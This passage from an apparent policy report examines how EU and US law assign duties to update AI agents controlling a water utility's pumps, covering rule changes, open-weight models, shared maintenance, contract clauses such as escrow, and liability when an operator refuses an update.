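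The table applies both laws to changes that a publisher might make. The answers are interpretations, since the Commission's guidance isn't binding and neither law mentions agents' rule sets.

| Change | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on silencing alarms | No new assessment, because the risk falls and the purpose stays the same | Very probably none |
| Guard model retrained for the same job | Usually none, if tests show no added risk | None if the provider planned for it; otherwise it depends on the effect |
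| Permission to exchange messages with contractors | Probably a new assessment, because outsiders gain a new way to reach the agent | Probably a new assessment if the agent is high-risk and the provider didn't plan for it |
| Control of pumps for an agent sold to write reports | A new assessment, unless the original one foresaw this use | A new assessment if the agent becomes a safety component |
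| Ban that also blocks the backup pump | Possibly, because the product must protect its essential functions | Possibly, because the agent may no longer work reliably in a storm |

The law thus separates stricter rules from looser ones in nearly the same way the utility already does. A publisher can send out most bans quickly but should expect paperwork for new permissions. Orrick notes that even when a new assessment is necessary, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests for aspects the change doesn't affect.

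Changes to a separately sold sandbox may take longer. The Cyber Resilience Act puts "container runtime systems", which run programs in isolated environments, in a class of products that an outside assessor must check. A sandbox like OpenShell could fall into that class.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives the utility more freedom with its own changes. Under that law, someone who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties only if they supply it to others commercially. The utility could therefore loosen its own agents' rules without a new assessment under the Act, but it might become a manufacturer if it sold the modified agents to a neighboring utility. The AI Act makes no such exception, so the utility would still have to check whether the change made it a provider.

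### The United States and Britain

The United States has update rules for some sectors, such as section 524B for medical devices and the patching standard for the power grid, but no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Congress has recently paid more attention to where models come from than to who maintains them. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). CDO Magazine reported that private companies could still legally use Chinese models in mid-2026, although several government agencies had restricted them.

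In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee recommended building an American alternative to Chinese models, finding out where those models are already running, and setting durable rules. If such rules excluded Chinese models from water systems, a utility might have to replace a model that worked well.

Britain has a narrower rule. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to state how long they will supply security updates, but they can choose the length. This helps buyers compare products but does little for a utility company.

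### Agents that nobody has to update

Suppose the utility had built its agents from a free model, a free agent program and a free sandbox. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, people who publish free and open-source software without making money from it are not manufacturers, so they don't have to provide fixes or a support period. Neither does a website that only hosts the files. The utility wouldn't be a manufacturer either, because it built the agents for its own use.

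Some open-weight models may fall outside this exemption. The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared under a license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The House committees report that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A model under such a license arguably isn't free software in the Act's sense, so a company that releases it commercially in the EU could be a manufacturer. Weights also may not count as software, which the Act defines as computer code. Neither argument is a reliable way for an operator to get a fix.

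Large companies already run models without a supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. The House report found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. This saves money and avoids dependence on the developer's servers, but it leaves both companies without a contract under which they could demand a repair.

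#### What it costs to remove a model later

The House committees compare these models with Chinese telephone-network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the warning that removing the models would also take several years and cost billions.

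The report's foreword gives a more moderate estimate for a single replacement. It attributes the years and billions to earlier technology and says that replacing AI models "can take months of work". It gives no calculation, and the committees want companies to stop using the models, but the estimate is plausible. At the utility, a new model would need one maintenance window to start running silently, a second to begin a trial on 20 agents and a third to reach all 400. That takes up to 90 days after the model is ready, not counting the work of adapting it.

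Finding every copy of a model may be harder than replacing one. The committees point out that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An operator can prepare by listing the model behind every agent, setting each agent's limits through rules and permissions that also work with a different model, and testing a second model before it needs one.

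### Who could take on the duty

Someone still has to watch for dangers, write fixes and test them when no supplier does. The operator has four main options.

| Option | What makes it work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An integrator sells the assembled agent | In the EU, it becomes the manufacturer and must handle flaws in the whole product | It may be unable to repair a model that someone else trained |
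| A foundation maintains the shared parts | Operators with the same problem divide the cost | It has few legal duties and depends on steady funding |
| An insurer or large buyer demands updates | Operators and suppliers lose coverage or sales if they refuse | It can require a fix but doesn't write one |
| The operator does everything | It knows its own equipment and needs nobody's permission | It sees few incidents and may lack the skills to retrain a guard |

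An integrator is usually the best choice because one company is then responsible for the whole agent. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the integrator to check the parts it uses, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in a part, it must fix the flaw, tell whoever maintains the part and share any fix it has developed. An integrator that can't retrain the model may still be able to block the dangerous behavior with a rule enforced outside the model. But a contractor that builds a custom agent for one business can agree on different terms with that customer and charge for security updates, so the utility should read those terms closely.

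Foundations fit the Act's category of "open-source software steward", an organization that supports free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop. It doesn't have to provide five years of support, and the authorities can't fine it under the Act. These light duties make it easier to start a foundation but give operators little to enforce.

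Sharing maintenance can save a lot of money. Suppose maintaining the common parts takes three people and costs €300,000 a year. The utility would pay €750 per agent if it did this alone. If 30 utilities of the same size shared the work, each would pay €10,000, or €25 per agent, but would still have to test the fixes on its own equipment.

A foundation may also fear lawsuits over a faulty fix. *AI Goes Off the Grid* proposes safe harbors, which would protect responsible actors from some liability. That could encourage more people to maintain free agents, but it would leave an injured person with fewer parties to seek compensation from. A safe harbor could reasonably require maintainers to test their fixes, warn users promptly and carry insurance.

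Insurers and buyers are most useful alongside one of the other options. The Cyber Resilience Act lets any organization set stricter requirements for what it buys. If several utilities refused to buy agents without a named maintainer, integrators would have a commercial reason to provide one. An operator that carries the duty alone should keep its agents simple, with narrow permissions and text rules that its own engineers can maintain.

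### What to ask for in a contract

An operator that buys its agents can use the contract to fill the gaps in the law. The figures below are suggestions for the utility.

| Clause | What to ask for | What the Cyber Resilience Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Support period | Fixes for the software, rules and guard model for as long as the utility plans to use the agents, including for dangerous behavior without an attacker | The minimum is usually five years, and accidental behavior may fall outside it |
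| Notice | A warning within two days of confirming a serious danger at any customer | Mandatory warnings concern exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| Right to test | The files, a list of changes and enough time to replay the utility's logs | The manufacturer must test its product, but not on the utility's equipment |
| Right to refuse | No loss of the license or of later fixes, and 12 months of fixes for the previous version | The manufacturer may be free to fix only the newest version |
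| Escrow | Everything another company would need to maintain the agents | Manufacturers should only consider releasing their source code when support ends |
| Orderly end | A year's notice, a last set of rules without an expiry date, and agents that run without license checks | A manufacturer that closes must tell users beforehand, but the Act sets no notice period |

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party keeps files and hands them over if an agreed event occurs. For the utility, these events should include the publisher's bankruptcy, the end of support and a failure to fix a serious danger within the agreed time. The files should include the source code, the tools for building it, the test cases and whatever is needed to retrain the guard. The utility also needs a license to modify them. Someone should build a working agent from the files once a year to check that nothing needed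 in an emergency is missing.

The publisher's signing key should normally stay out of escrow, because whoever obtained it could sign updates for all of the publisher's customers. The utility doesn't need it, because its stations already accept bundles signed with the utility's own key. An operator whose software accepts only one built-in key should ask for a way to replace that key instead.

### If the operator refuses an update and harm follows

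The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require operators to install updates, but refusing one can weaken their legal position. A product has to meet the Act's requirements only if the user has installed the necessary security updates. If the utility refuses a fix for a known flaw and an attacker then floods a street, the publisher can point to the fix it offered.

People who suffer harm may also have a claim under the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for unsafe products even if they weren't at fault. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals note that a lack of security updates could trigger this liability. A publisher that offered a working fix in time has a good defence against such a claim.

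The table gives the likely position in five cases. National laws on negligence differ, so a court could decide otherwise.

| What happened before the harm | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The publisher knew of the danger and offered no fix | The publisher, and the utility if it also knew and took no interim measure |
| The publisher offered a sound fix, and the utility refused it and did nothing else | The utility |
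| The fix stopped a pump in tests, so the utility refused it and narrowed the agents' permissions | Possibly both, but the utility can show that it acted with care |
| The utility installed the fix, and the fix stopped a pump | The publisher, and the utility if it skipped its own tests |
| The utility had built the agents from free parts | The utility |

The third case shows why a right to refuse an update is of little use without a record of the refusal. Whoever refuses should write down the reason, the test results, the interim control and a date for reconsidering the decision, much as the grid standard requires when a company doesn't install a patch. The contract can then settle how the utility and the publisher share the cost of a claim, but the owner of a flooded house, who never signed it, can still sue either of them.
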